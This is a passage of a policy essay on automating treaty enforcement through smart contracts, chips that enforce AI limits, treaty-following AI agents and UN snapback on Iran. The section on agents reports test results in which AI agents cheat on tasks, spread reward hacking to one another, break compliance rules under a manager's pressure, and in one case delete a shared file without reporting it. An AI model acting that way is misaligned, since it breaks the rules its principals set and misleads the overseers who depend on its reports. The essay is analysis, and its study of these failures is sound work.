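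More recently, *Farewell to Westphalia* (Hope and Ludlow, 2025), a book that advocates blockchain-based alternatives to the nation state, suggests training AI to recognise the mistreatment of prisoners. If the AI reported abuse, a smart contract could issue a warning or deduct a fine from the offender's stake. Hope and Ludlow also imagine bots that check whether an army has left a disputed area. Both sides could inspect the software to confirm that it recorded only what the treaty covered, whereas a human inspector might be biased or steal secrets. This is an advantage for states that fear spying. However, guards could evade even better image recognition by moving prisoners out of the camera's view, and Hope and Ludlow concede that there are limits to how reliably oracles can report events in the world.

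### When the currency falls

Suppose that each country would gain 10 from a surprise attack and has staked 12. If the oracle never errs, an attacker loses 2 overall, so the treaty deters an attack. If the cryptocurrency then loses a quarter of its value, the stake is worth 9 and an attacker gains 1 overall. The treaty no longer deters an attack, even though the code is unchanged and the contract would still carry out the penalty perfectly.

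The fall in the stakes' value would also remove the deterrent for both countries on the same day, and each would know that the other had less to lose. For two states that already fear a first strike, this could be worse than having no treaty. The contract could require them to top up their stakes whenever the price dropped, but a government considering an attack would be the least willing to pay.

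The countries could stake more at the start. Each would need to deposit more than 13.3 to allow for the currency losing a quarter of its value, or more than 20 to allow for it losing half. An unreliable oracle raises the required deposit further. If it detects nine attacks in ten and wrongly accuses a peaceful country one time in ten, a stake of 12 deters only as much as a certain loss of 9.6, which is too little even if the currency holds its value. The minimum rises to 12.5 with a steady currency and to about 16.7 if the currency might fall by a quarter.

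Larger stakes tie up more money and increase the reward for cheating. Because the aggressor's stake goes to the victim, a country can win the whole sum by faking an attack on itself or bribing the arbitrator. A rise in the currency's value would have the same effect as larger stakes. Tether, a cryptocurrency designed to keep its value at one dollar, would avoid most of the fluctuation, but Lehmann notes that a single company manages it, so A and B would have to trust that company.

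### The theft that people reversed

The main appeal of smart contracts is that nobody can interfere once they are running. The legal scholar Amir Bushansky, in *Smart Contracts*, describes them as operating "without reliance on human discretion or centralized enforcement", and a theft in 2016 tested that claim.

In April of that year, about 11,000 people put 150 million dollars into The DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain. By Hope and Ludlow's account, it had no employees or managers. Investors would vote on proposals, and smart contracts would pay out the money. On 17 June an attacker exploited a mistake in the code. Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) compares the mistake to a cash machine that hands over cash before deducting it from the account, letting a customer withdraw the same balance repeatedly. The attacker took nearly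 four million ether, Ethereum's currency, worth about 50 million dollars at the time according to The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack*, though Fortune puts the loss at roughly 60 million.

Some people argued that the money now belonged to the attacker, who had done only what the software allowed, but most of the network disagreed. On 20 July, 33 days after the theft, Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin announced that the miners, who ran the computers that processed transactions, had adopted new software that returned the money to investors. A minority refused to switch and kept using the original ledger, which became known as Ethereum Classic. The theft was not reversed on that ledger, and *The Bizarre Fallout of Ethereum's Epic Fail* (Morris, 2016) reported in September that the attacker was able to sell some of the stolen currency.

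People can therefore overrule the code if enough of those who run the network agree. Hope and Ludlow, who want more of the world to run on blockchains, conclude that the technology offers "a reassignment of trust" from institutions to programmers and network operators. The power to reverse a payment has some appeal for a treaty, because the operators could undo a penalty triggered by a false alarm. But neither A nor B would have chosen these people as judges, and in 2016 nobody had agreed beforehand on how to handle an attack. A country that had just lost billions would have a strong reason to campaign for a reversal. If the network split again, B would be compensated in one version of the treaty and not in the other, and the value of the compensation would depend on which version traders preferred.

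A government could also pressure the operators directly. The United States imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency payments to hide their origin. According to Hope and Ludlow, it also took servers offline and had the main developer arrested. They counted about 6,500 computers running the Ethereum network in 2024 and thought a powerful state could pressure that many operators into blocking transactions. A and B could instead run a private blockchain that only approved members can write to, as Reinsberg proposed for the Paris Agreement. With only two members, though, each could refuse to confirm its own fine.

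The original mistake in the code also matters, because a treaty is harder to translate into a program than an investment fund's rules are. As of 2025, there were no agreed standards for auditing smart contracts, according to Georgetown University's *Smart Contracts* (2025). Even a flawless audit can show only that the program does what its designers intended, not that they foresaw every situation the treaty would have to cover.

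### Escrow without a blockchain

Lehmann concludes that a smart treaty is essentially an escrow account, in which a third party holds money until the parties meet agreed conditions. States have used ordinary escrow for large sums, given here in 2024 dollars. Iran deposited 3.95 billion dollars under the Algiers Accords of 1981, which ended its hostage crisis with the United States. In 2003 Libya deposited 4.6 billion dollars with a Swiss bank so that other countries would lift sanctions over the bombing of Pan Am flight 103.

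Both cases show that governments will place billions of dollars beyond their own control, but they are weaker evidence that a deposit can prevent a war. Libya was paying to settle a past crime, not staking money on its future behaviour. A government willing to pay for a war may also consider a few billion dollars a small extra expense.

Ordinary escrow avoids most of the problems in Lehmann's example. The account can hold dollars, and a bank can replace a lost password or correct a mistaken transfer. But the country where the bank is located could freeze the money or take sides. Lehmann thinks the main advantage of a smart treaty is that it puts the funds outside every country's jurisdiction, although the Tornado Cash case suggests that a great power could still interfere.

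He also asks why states have not used escrow more often, but does not answer. Reinsberg's doubts about his own proposal suggest an answer. A powerful state that expects to be punished for any violation will either stay out of the agreement or promise only what it already meant to do. If that is why escrow is rare, the difficulty is persuading governments to risk their money at all, and moving the account to a blockchain does little to help.

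### Where the method fits

Automatic payment also requires the parties to specify every contingency in advance, but governments often want vague language and escape clauses in case circumstances change. Reinsberg considers this a more serious problem than the shortage of good oracles.

Smart contracts therefore suit agreements about routine, easily checked acts, such as delivering goods. *The Fine Print in Smart Contracts*, an economics paper, uses a simple model of international trade to show that when performance is easier to verify, parties can make deals they otherwise could not. In a separate article, Reinsberg argues for using smart contracts in foreign aid, where states struggle to make credible commitments to one another. Hope and Ludlow suggest using them for reparations, with the full sum deposited at the start and released over time. In any of these cases, a mistaken payment is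 unlikely to be a disaster, because the parties can correct it in a later instalment. Smart contracts suit a non-aggression treaty much less well, because the facts may be in dispute, the gain from cheating may exceed any sum a government would agree to stake, and a refund cannot undo an invasion that followed a false accusation.

Smart treaties were still hypothetical when Lehmann wrote in March 2025. The closest state project Reinsberg mentioned was a plan by the Pacific Alliance, a trade bloc of Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru, to monitor emissions on a blockchain. He mentioned no deposits or fines. Inkstick's *Can Blockchain Technology Build Trust* argues for that kind of use because countries that distrust one another could start negotiations from a record that none of them controls. They could then leave decisions about penalties to people.

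## The case for enforcing AI limits inside chips and AI agents

Mistaken fines can be refunded, but even a justified fine doesn't undo the violation. A state that trains an AI system larger than an agreement allows still has the system after losing its deposit. Some researchers would therefore use automation to prevent violations. The chips that train large AI systems could contain a mechanism that blocks forbidden work, and AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, could refuse orders that would break a treaty.

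Prevention would also allow weaker threats to deter cheating. If chips block a share *b* of attempts, and a blocked attempt gains nothing, the expected gain from cheating falls from *G* in the earlier inequality to (1 − *b*) × *G*. The reluctant alliance's threat, worth 8, is too weak to deter a violator who expects to gain 10, but it would be enough if chips blocked more than one attempt in five.

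Chips are a convenient place for such controls. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that chips are physical objects, unlike data and algorithms, which anyone can copy. Leading developers may train a system on more than 100,000 chips, and a few companies, mostly in the United States and allied countries, dominate the supply.

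### How a chip could enforce a limit

One option is to make each chip require an operating licence, a message that an authority signs cryptographically so that nobody else can forge it. Each licence would cover a limited amount of use, after which the chip would slow down or stop. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a design with thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip. Each block counts down an allowance and halts a piece of essential circuitry at zero. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would have half a percent as many transistors as Nvidia's H100 chip, which has 80 billion. In a RAND design, a chip with an expired licence drops to 1 percent of its normal performance.

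A location check relies on the speed of light. If a chip answers a trusted server within a millisecond, it can be at most 150 kilometres away. A slower answer doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because a congested network also causes delays. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than a million dollars to set up and run for several years. A region lock would add enforcement by shutting down any chip that could not confirm it was in a permitted area.

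A compute cap counts the calculations in a training run and halts the run at a ceiling. The H100 chip already has counters that could do some of this, but engineers built them for debugging, not to resist a hostile owner. Because a large run uses thousands of chips at once, some proposals would also limit how fast a chip can exchange data with chips outside its approved group. That limit is becoming less effective. Ansari notes that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) using computers on different continents linked by ordinary internet connections.

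A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would bring these functions together. It is a second processor that shares a tamper-protected enclosure with the AI chip and monitors the instructions and data going in and out. It could produce records that prove to outsiders how much computing a training run used, or block work that breaks a rule. If someone forced the enclosure open, the flexHEG would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

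Aarne and Petrie (2025) acknowledge in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* that programmable rules have limits. To enforce a ban on dangerous computing, someone would have to write a program that could tell whether any given computation was dangerous. Often the danger depends on what people later do with the result, which the chip cannot detect. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips block a few clearly defined kinds of training and that developers share safety test results for other powerful models.

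### A rule for everyone or a switch for one party

The same hardware could enforce a common limit or punish one state. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop anyone from training models above an agreed size. It compares a built-in cap to payroll tax, which employers withhold before workers receive their wages. Fining a data centre after a violation is more like collecting back taxes. A cap that binds every party applies even when no one has done anything wrong, so it is not a punishment.

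Cutting off one state's licences because it broke the agreement is a punishment. Letting a program do so by itself would delegate the authority to punish. Aarne and Petrie call such powers "discretionary enforcement" and treat them as an optional addition to an agreement.

Expiring licences would ease the sanctioners' dilemma. As with snapback, nobody has to act to punish a violator, because its chips stop working unless someone renews their licence. But a lost signing key or an unrelated quarrel could also stop the chips of a state that had complied.

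Aarne and Petrie consider giving each bloc of states the power to disable much of the others' AI computing. They would not expect the blocs to use this power regularly, but a state that was falling behind could use the threat to bargain for a slower pace or a share of the leader's technology. Aarne and Petrie describe this as a less explosive version of a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, in which states deter one another from seeking dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

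A narrower use would be to cancel the licences of chips reported missing. A government might report that some chips had disappeared in transit when it had moved them to a secret data centre. Other states could ask it to agree to cancel those chips' licences. If the chips were lost, the government would give up nothing by agreeing, so a refusal would suggest it still had them.

### Two designs for an agreement

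Aarne and Petrie set out two ways to build an international agreement on flexHEG chips. In a verification agreement, each state fits flexHEG processors to a significant share of its data-centre chips and uses them to prove that it is keeping to the agreed limits. The processors don't block anything, so people keep all the authority to punish. If a state breaks the limits or stops providing proof, the other states retaliate themselves, probably by dropping the limits too.

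In a ruleset agreement, the chips enforce the limits. The basic version works like this:

1. During assembly, the manufacturer stores in each processor the public keys of the approvers, who would probably be major states or groups of states. A public key lets the processor check a signature but not create one.
2. The approvers negotiate a set of rules, and each signs it with its private key.
3. The processor installs the rules only if every approver has signed.
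4. The rules expire after a set time, for example three months, which a clock on the device measures.
5. If the owner has not installed a new version by then, the device locks down or falls back on a permanent baseline.

Rules expire so that nobody can keep using an old version. Without a deadline, a state could wait for its rivals to install stricter rules and leave its own chips as they were. But expiry also means that every chip could lock down at once if negotiations failed. A state that had secretly removed the limits from its own chips could refuse to sign in order to shut down everyone else's.

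To avoid this, the approvers could let some fraction of them extend the existing rules. The right fraction is hard to choose. If one signature is enough, a state can publicly accept stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for a hidden data centre. If there are three approvers and an extension takes two signatures, any two can block it and make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie suggest the approvers could keep their signing keys inside flexHEG processors, which would number every signature and prevent an approver from signing two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

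The baseline would guarantee access to some computing power whatever happened in the negotiations. Small clusters with slow connections could run anything, and owners could always run models that the approvers had once accepted as safe. A lapse would then interrupt AI research but not hospitals or businesses that relied on existing models. Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights, but warn that it would be very hard to build into early versions.

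Requiring every signature gives each approver a veto. This protects a state from rules its rivals write against it, such as a limit on a type of chip that only it uses. It also means that the approver most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules can be. Some people might want the veto to also cover extensions, so that AI development could continue only with the consent of every major power. Aarne and Petrie think this would be more practical if the veto covered only research chips, and chips that run existing models stayed under the baseline.

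### When cheating would pay

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to test whether two rivals would keep such an agreement. If both comply, they preserve the present balance of power and avoid disaster, which is worth 1 to each. If one cheats and the other finds out, both race to build the most powerful AI. Winning the race is worth *W*. Losing is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe such as a great-power war or the loss of human control over AI. Let *k* be the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and *w* the chance that the first to cheat wins if it does not. Complying is the better choice when

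*W* × (1 − *k*) × *w* < 1.

Suppose winning is worth 1.5 and the first to cheat has a 75 percent chance of winning. The left-hand side is then 1.125 × (1 − *k*), which falls below 1, making complying the better choice, once the risk of catastrophe passes one in nine, or about 11 percent. The table gives this threshold for other values.

| Chance that the first to cheat wins | If winning is worth 1.5 | If winning is worth 2 |
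|---|---|---|
| 50% | No risk needed | Any risk above 0% |
| 60% | No risk needed | 17% |
| 75% | 11% | 33% |
| 90% | 26% | 44% |

Aarne and Petrie consider a 10 percent risk plausible. They argue that the risk would be higher in an uncontrolled race, and higher again if it included wars. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, the median respondent saw at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. But an agreement depends on what governments believe, and researchers' estimates of 10 percent will not restrain a government that thinks the danger is 2 percent.

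The result also depends on the value assigned to losing. Aarne and Petrie admit that a state would probably rather lose to a human rival than suffer a catastrophe. If losing is worth 0.5, for instance, the threshold in the main example rises from 11 to 20 percent, because cheating becomes less risky.

The appendix also misstates the risk above which cheating is never worthwhile, whatever the chance of winning. It gives this threshold as 1/*W*, but the inequality implies 1 − 1/*W*. If winning is worth 1.5, the threshold is therefore one third, not two thirds. Even the corrected threshold is too simple because, as Aarne and Petrie note, a state certain of winning could give up part of its lead to make its AI safer, and cheating might then be worthwhile.

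Each side also has to trust the other. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent and the other numbers stay as in the main example. A state that cheats first expects 0.9, less than the 1 it gets if both comply, but a state whose rival cheats first expects only 0.3. If both cheat at once and have equal chances, each expects 0.6. A state then does better by complying only if it thinks the chance that its rival is about to cheat is below one in four. Proof of compliance helps keep that estimate low.

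A state that is already ahead has less reason to join. A leader with an 80 percent chance of winning outside the agreement would join only if it believed the risk of catastrophe was above about 17 percent. If its rival offered concessions that made the agreement worth 1.1 to the leader, that threshold would fall to about 8 percent.

### When only one side escapes

The two designs differ most in *w*, the advantage of cheating first. Under a verification agreement, a state that detects cheating can lift its own limits at once, so the cheater gains only a small lead and *w* stays near 50 percent. The threat to retaliate is also credible, because once its rival is racing, a state does better to race too. An embargo hurts the state that imposes it, but this retaliation only means resuming work the state had given up for the agreement. Together, the small lead and the credible threat make the agreement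 self-enforcing within the model.

Under a ruleset agreement, a state that wants to cheat must first defeat the restrictions on its own chips. If it succeeds, its rival's chips still enforce the rules. The rival must then find its own way around the restrictions or manufacture new chips, and the cheat can refuse to sign any update that would loosen them. If this raised *w* to 90 percent, the agreement would hold only if both sides put the risk of catastrophe above 26 percent. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect the verification design to be more stable, although the ruleset design looks like the firmer commitment.

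The harm from an escape would depend on how it happened. Tampering with chips one at a time is slow, and inspectors might notice. A software flaw that freed many chips at once would be much worse, and Aarne and Petrie think the possibility alone might deter major states from signing.

Verification alone leaves both sides with large numbers of unrestricted chips that they could turn to forbidden work on the day the agreement collapsed. Under a ruleset enforced inside the chips, states would have to build new chips before they could race at full speed. The ruleset would also still bind chips smuggled out of inspectors' reach. If a few hours of forbidden computing could produce a decisive advantage, detection would come too late and only prevention would help. Aarne and Petrie did not find that plausible in April 2025, but this is the part of their argument that faster AI progress is most likely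 to undermine.

### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

Maas and Olasunkanmi's *Treaty-Following AI* (2025) proposes building the restraint into AI agents instead. States are likely to use agents for economic planning, logistics, intelligence and military work. A treaty-following agent would carry out its government's instructions unless doing so would violate a designated treaty. Before acting, it would reason in writing about whether the treaty allowed the action. A government that wanted to cheat would have to find people or other software to do it.

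Maas and Olasunkanmi hope this would make agreements possible where monitoring would otherwise be too intrusive, and keep agents from exploiting loopholes. They would also hold a state legally responsible for what its agents do, so other states could still punish violations in the usual ways. *Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies a technical gap in the proposal, the assumption that an agent can reflect on a legal question and then decide to refuse.

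Tests of how well agents obey simpler rules give some idea of how safe that assumption is. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, listed how often agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the worst result was 62.8 percent, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also describes an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage but deleted a file another team was using and did not report the deletion.

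These tasks did not involve treaties, but the best score shows how much reliability a treaty might need. An agent with a 0.8 percent chance of breaking a rule on each task would have a 55 percent chance of at least one violation in 100 independent tasks. That might be tolerable for customs paperwork, but it would not be for a ban on cyberattacks against power grids, where a rival might take a single violation for a deliberate attack.

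Violations may also spread from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 percent of agents cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. A few violations could therefore quickly become widespread in a ministry with thousands of connected agents.

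A treaty-following agent would also have to resist its own government, which is harder than resisting a shortcut. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models as purchasing assistants for a company. Legal staff had added a rule that large purchases must come from environmentally certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier cost 2,400 dollars more than the cheapest uncertified one. Across all conditions, the models' compliance rates ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 percent. Pressure from a manager to save money led to many violations.

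Penalties could backfire too. When the rule was a plain command that didn't mention a fine, ten of the twelve models obeyed it every time. When Okamoto and colleagues added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, five models still obeyed every time, but compliance by Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100 to 34 percent. Some models apparently treated the fine as a price. An agent that did the same with a treaty might violate it whenever the expected penalty was smaller than the gain. Most of the twelve were open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and none was among the strongest of late 2026, so newer agents may do better.

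*Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found a similar weakness. When users told agents to disregard copyright, open-weight models chose far more protected material, while proprietary models were harder to sway. Explicit instructions to obey the law greatly reduced violations in every model family. This is encouraging for a government that wants its agents to comply, but less reassuring to rivals who worry that the government doesn't want them to.

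Such a government could also retrain or replace its agents. Its rivals would need proof of which model it was running, and Aarne and Petrie think the strongest proof would come from running the model on flexHEG chips. Treaty-following agents would then depend on the same hardware as the other proposals.

### Backdoors

A state has to trust that the hardware has no backdoor, a hidden way for someone else to read data or take control. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, as well as claims that Nvidia could already track chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

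Those lawmakers had introduced the Chip Security Act that May. The bill aims to stop smuggling by requiring a way to check where exported chips are, through inspections, statements by companies or location signals. In March 2026, the American chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored it, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relayed his account from MIT Technology Review.

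In mid-November 2026, the bill was one of three on chip security that lawmakers were considering for the annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, wrote that the final text was due in December. The version that a House committee passed in March would give the government up to a year to require a mechanism that can detect diverted chips. Rehman objected that this version mentions only "periodic" inspections, which an owner could prepare for, and argued that inspectors should arrive at random or at short notice. Detecting a diverted chip is very different from disabling it, but that may not reassure a buyer who already suspects a hidden switch.

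Aarne and Petrie take the risk of backdoors seriously, and mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They prefer an open design that experts from rival states develop or review together, with a written justification for every choice. If the states cannot cooperate that closely, each bloc could supply its own security processor, and the chip would run only when the outputs of both matched. Each processor would then block the use of a backdoor in the other, but a fault in either would stop the chip.

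Manufacturing is harder to check than a chip's design. Ansari argues that even a powerful state could not practically alter thousands of finished chips one by one, but that one that compromised a factory could affect a whole production run. He thinks the aim should be to ensure that tampering leaves evidence inspectors can find later, as with nuclear inspections, rather than to make chips perfectly tamper-proof.

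### Who could switch off whose chips

Those who officially held the power to disable chips could also abuse it. Ansari calls this mainly a political problem, since today the power would give a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, leverage over all the others. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, inspects nuclear plants with its members' consent and cannot turn them off remotely. A government could also use the power at home against its critics or against competitors of the companies it favours.

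Aarne and Petrie propose sharing the power to disable chips. A chip could keep running as long as any one of several major states had signed its licence, so they could disable it only if they all agreed. This protects against abuse, but a major state could license its own chips after breaking the agreement, so the penalty would work only against smaller states and private groups. If every state had to sign, any one of them could shut down the others' chips by refusing. A majority rule would let two of three blocs disable the third's chips, the outcome a bloc with two rivals has most reason to fear.

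Shared rules avoid much of this difficulty, because they apply to everyone and no approver can change them alone. States could also agree that rules may only become looser, so that signing would never expose them to harsher restrictions later. But they could not then tighten the rules in response to a newly discovered danger.

Buyers might accept some outside control in return for better access to chips. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that governments might have less need to extend export bans to more countries if they could verify where chips were and how people used them. They add that a government would need extremely high confidence before lifting an existing ban.

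### How long it would take

Ansari rated 20 hardware-level mechanisms in April 2026 and found that the ones a treaty most needs are the least developed. Governments can already inspect data centres, restrict exports and have cloud companies cut off customers. Software location checks need only engineering work. Tamper-resistant caps on compute, flexHEG processors and built-in off-switches still need research, and a system in which several governments must jointly approve a training run is speculative.

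Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. If leading chip companies had started in April 2026, enough would be in use between late 2031 and 2034. Governments might speed this up in an emergency, but the older chips would still be in data centres.

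Delay also weakens the controls, which depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips. China is investing heavily in its own production. Better training methods also let developers reach a given level of ability with less computing power, so a cap that restrains them today may not restrain them in five years. An AI agreement signed before the new chips are widespread would have to rely largely on inspectors and on penalties that governments impose themselves.

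## The case for automatic sanctions that people can start or stop

Governments that impose penalties themselves can still decide in advance what happens if they later fail to agree. Normally, a violator goes unpunished until enough states vote to punish it. Governments can reverse this default so that the penalty takes effect unless enough states vote to stop it. People still decide whether to start the process and whether to call it off, but a deadlock now results in a penalty.

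The arrangement automates only the decision to punish, which is the step that the sanctioners' dilemma undermines. Inspectors and diplomats still decide whether anyone has cheated. The arrangement needs no sensors, code or special chips. The best-known example is snapback, the rule that restored United Nations sanctions on Iran in September 2025.

### How a veto can restore sanctions

A UN Security Council resolution on sanctions passes only if at least nine of the 15 members vote for it and none of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) votes against it. Any permanent member can therefore protect an ally from UN sanctions.

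The veto was a problem in 2015, when Iran agreed with the Security Council's five permanent members, Germany and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme. Under the deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran would give up two thirds of its centrifuges and 98 percent of its enriched uranium, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). In return, the Council would lift the sanctions it had imposed in six resolutions between 2006 and 2010. But if Iran then cheated, a single veto could stop the Council from restoring them.

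Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, got around this by changing the question that the Council would vote on. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran’s nuclear programme*, set out the procedure:

1. A state taking part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" of the deal's commitments. It is supposed to try the deal's own dispute procedure first.
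2. Any Council member can then propose a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody does so within 10 days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council votes within 30 days of the notification.
4. If the resolution fails, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

Vetoing this resolution brings the sanctions back, so a permanent member that wants them can restore them alone, and other permanent members can't use their vetoes to prevent it. Sievers and Daws pointed out that the resolution also fails if fewer than nine members support it, so the votes of the ten elected members matter too.

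The effect is easy to see with the split that the Council reached in September 2025, when four members, including China and Russia, wanted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine did not, and two abstained. Assuming that everyone would have taken the same side in an ordinary vote, the wording decides the outcome:

| Proposal | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the sanctions | 9 | 4, including 2 permanent members | Sanctions stay lifted |
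| Keep the sanctions lifted | 4 | 9, including 3 permanent members | Sanctions return |

A reversed default also makes it easier to punish a state that has complied. Suppose that after a real violation each permanent member has a 70 percent chance of supporting sanctions and otherwise opposes them. If they decide independently, an ordinary proposal has only a 17 percent chance of avoiding a veto. Under snapback, the chance that at least one of the five will insist on sanctions is 99.8 percent. If each instead has a 5 percent chance of wanting to punish a state that has kept the agreement, an ordinary proposal has almost no chance of avoiding a veto, but the chance that at least one member will insist on sanctions under snapback is 23 percent.

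Governments do not decide independently, so these figures are only an illustration. In the earlier inequality, snapback raises *q*, the chance that a report leads to punishment, but it can also raise *f*, the chance of a false report, because one hostile government can make the accusation. The effect of snapback therefore depends heavily on who has the right to start the process.

### The American attempt of 2020

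President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions, although Iran was complying. A year later Iran began to exceed the deal's limits. On 14 August 2020 the United States asked the Council to extend an expiring arms embargo on Iran, but only the Dominican Republic voted with it. Six days later, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Council of Iran's violations and demanded snapback, as Davenport (2020) reported in *Nations Rebuff U.S. on Iran*.

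Resolution 2231 gave this right to any "JCPOA participant State". The Trump administration argued that the resolution's text still listed the United States as a participant. Britain, France and Germany answered that the United States had stopped being one in 2018, so its notification had no legal effect. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser at the time of the withdrawal, also rejected the administration's argument as "too cute by half".

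If the notification was valid, the Council's president had to put a resolution to a vote. Dian Triansyah Djani, the Indonesian ambassador who held the rotating presidency, consulted the other members and declined to act. By then every member except the Dominican Republic had told him the American move was illegal, according to PBS's *UN Security Council rejects US call for sanctions against Iran*. The United States declared in September that the sanctions were back. Most other governments ignored the declaration, and the Biden administration withdrew it in February 2021.

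Under a smart contract, the sanctions would have returned regardless of what the other members thought, if the United States had held a key that could start the process and nobody had cancelled it in 2018. The diplomats instead relied on an override that nobody had written into the resolution. It worked because they nearly all agreed that the United States had no right to make the accusation. The same override would be a poor safeguard for a state with fewer friends, and a Council president who sided with a violator could abuse it.

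### The snapback of 2025

The right to use snapback was due to expire on 18 October 2025, along with the rest of Resolution 2231. By mid-2025, Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from the 90 percent used in weapons. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

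The expiry date put Britain, France and Germany under pressure to act. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association explained in Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back* that the Council was unlikely to put new pressure on Iran once the mechanism lapsed. The three governments offered to extend the mechanism by six months if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and dealt with the question of its enriched uranium. With no agreement close, they notified the Council on 28 August.

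The 30-day wait led to some progress. On 9 September in Cairo, Iran and the IAEA agreed on an arrangement for resuming inspections. The Europeans considered it insufficient because it set no dates for visiting the bombed sites. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, later suggested that Iran and France had moved closer to a compromise, but that France could not get American approval.

On 19 September the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution needed nine votes and received four, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto. The reversed default mattered because China and Russia could have vetoed an ordinary proposal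 to restore the sanctions.

China and Russia made a last attempt on 26 September, proposing to extend Resolution 2231 until 18 April 2026, but the proposal failed by the same margin. The sanctions, including an arms embargo, returned at the end of 27 September, Greenwich time, along with bans on uranium enrichment and on work related to ballistic missiles.

Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, called the decision "unfair, unjust, and illegal" but said Iran would stay in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran also said it would suspend the Cairo arrangement, as Davenport (2025) reported in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Inspectors had already lost access to the bombed sites in June, but when the Europeans carried out their threat, they lost the one concession it had helped produce. A state that responds to punishment by shutting out inspectors lowers *p*, the chance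 that they will detect its next violation.

### Sanctions without a committee

Russia's ambassador told the Council on 26 September, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* also records Araghchi's view that any attempt to revive the sanctions was "null and void". In a statement published by Iran Watch, Russia argued that the European notification did not meet the resolution's requirements and therefore placed no obligations on other states. It later argued that Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council had finished with the Iranian nuclear question.

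Western governments held that the sanctions bound every UN member. States were following two versions of the law, much as Ethereum's users followed two ledgers after the theft from The DAO.

To enforce a Council resolution, each government has to order its own banks to freeze accounts and its own customs officers to search ships. The Council has little power over a government that refuses. Britain announced sanctions on more than 70 Iranian people and organisations on 29 September 2025 and then reapplied 121 older designations, according to Wired-Gov, a British public-sector news site. Davenport had warned before the vote that Russia and China might not apply the measures at all.

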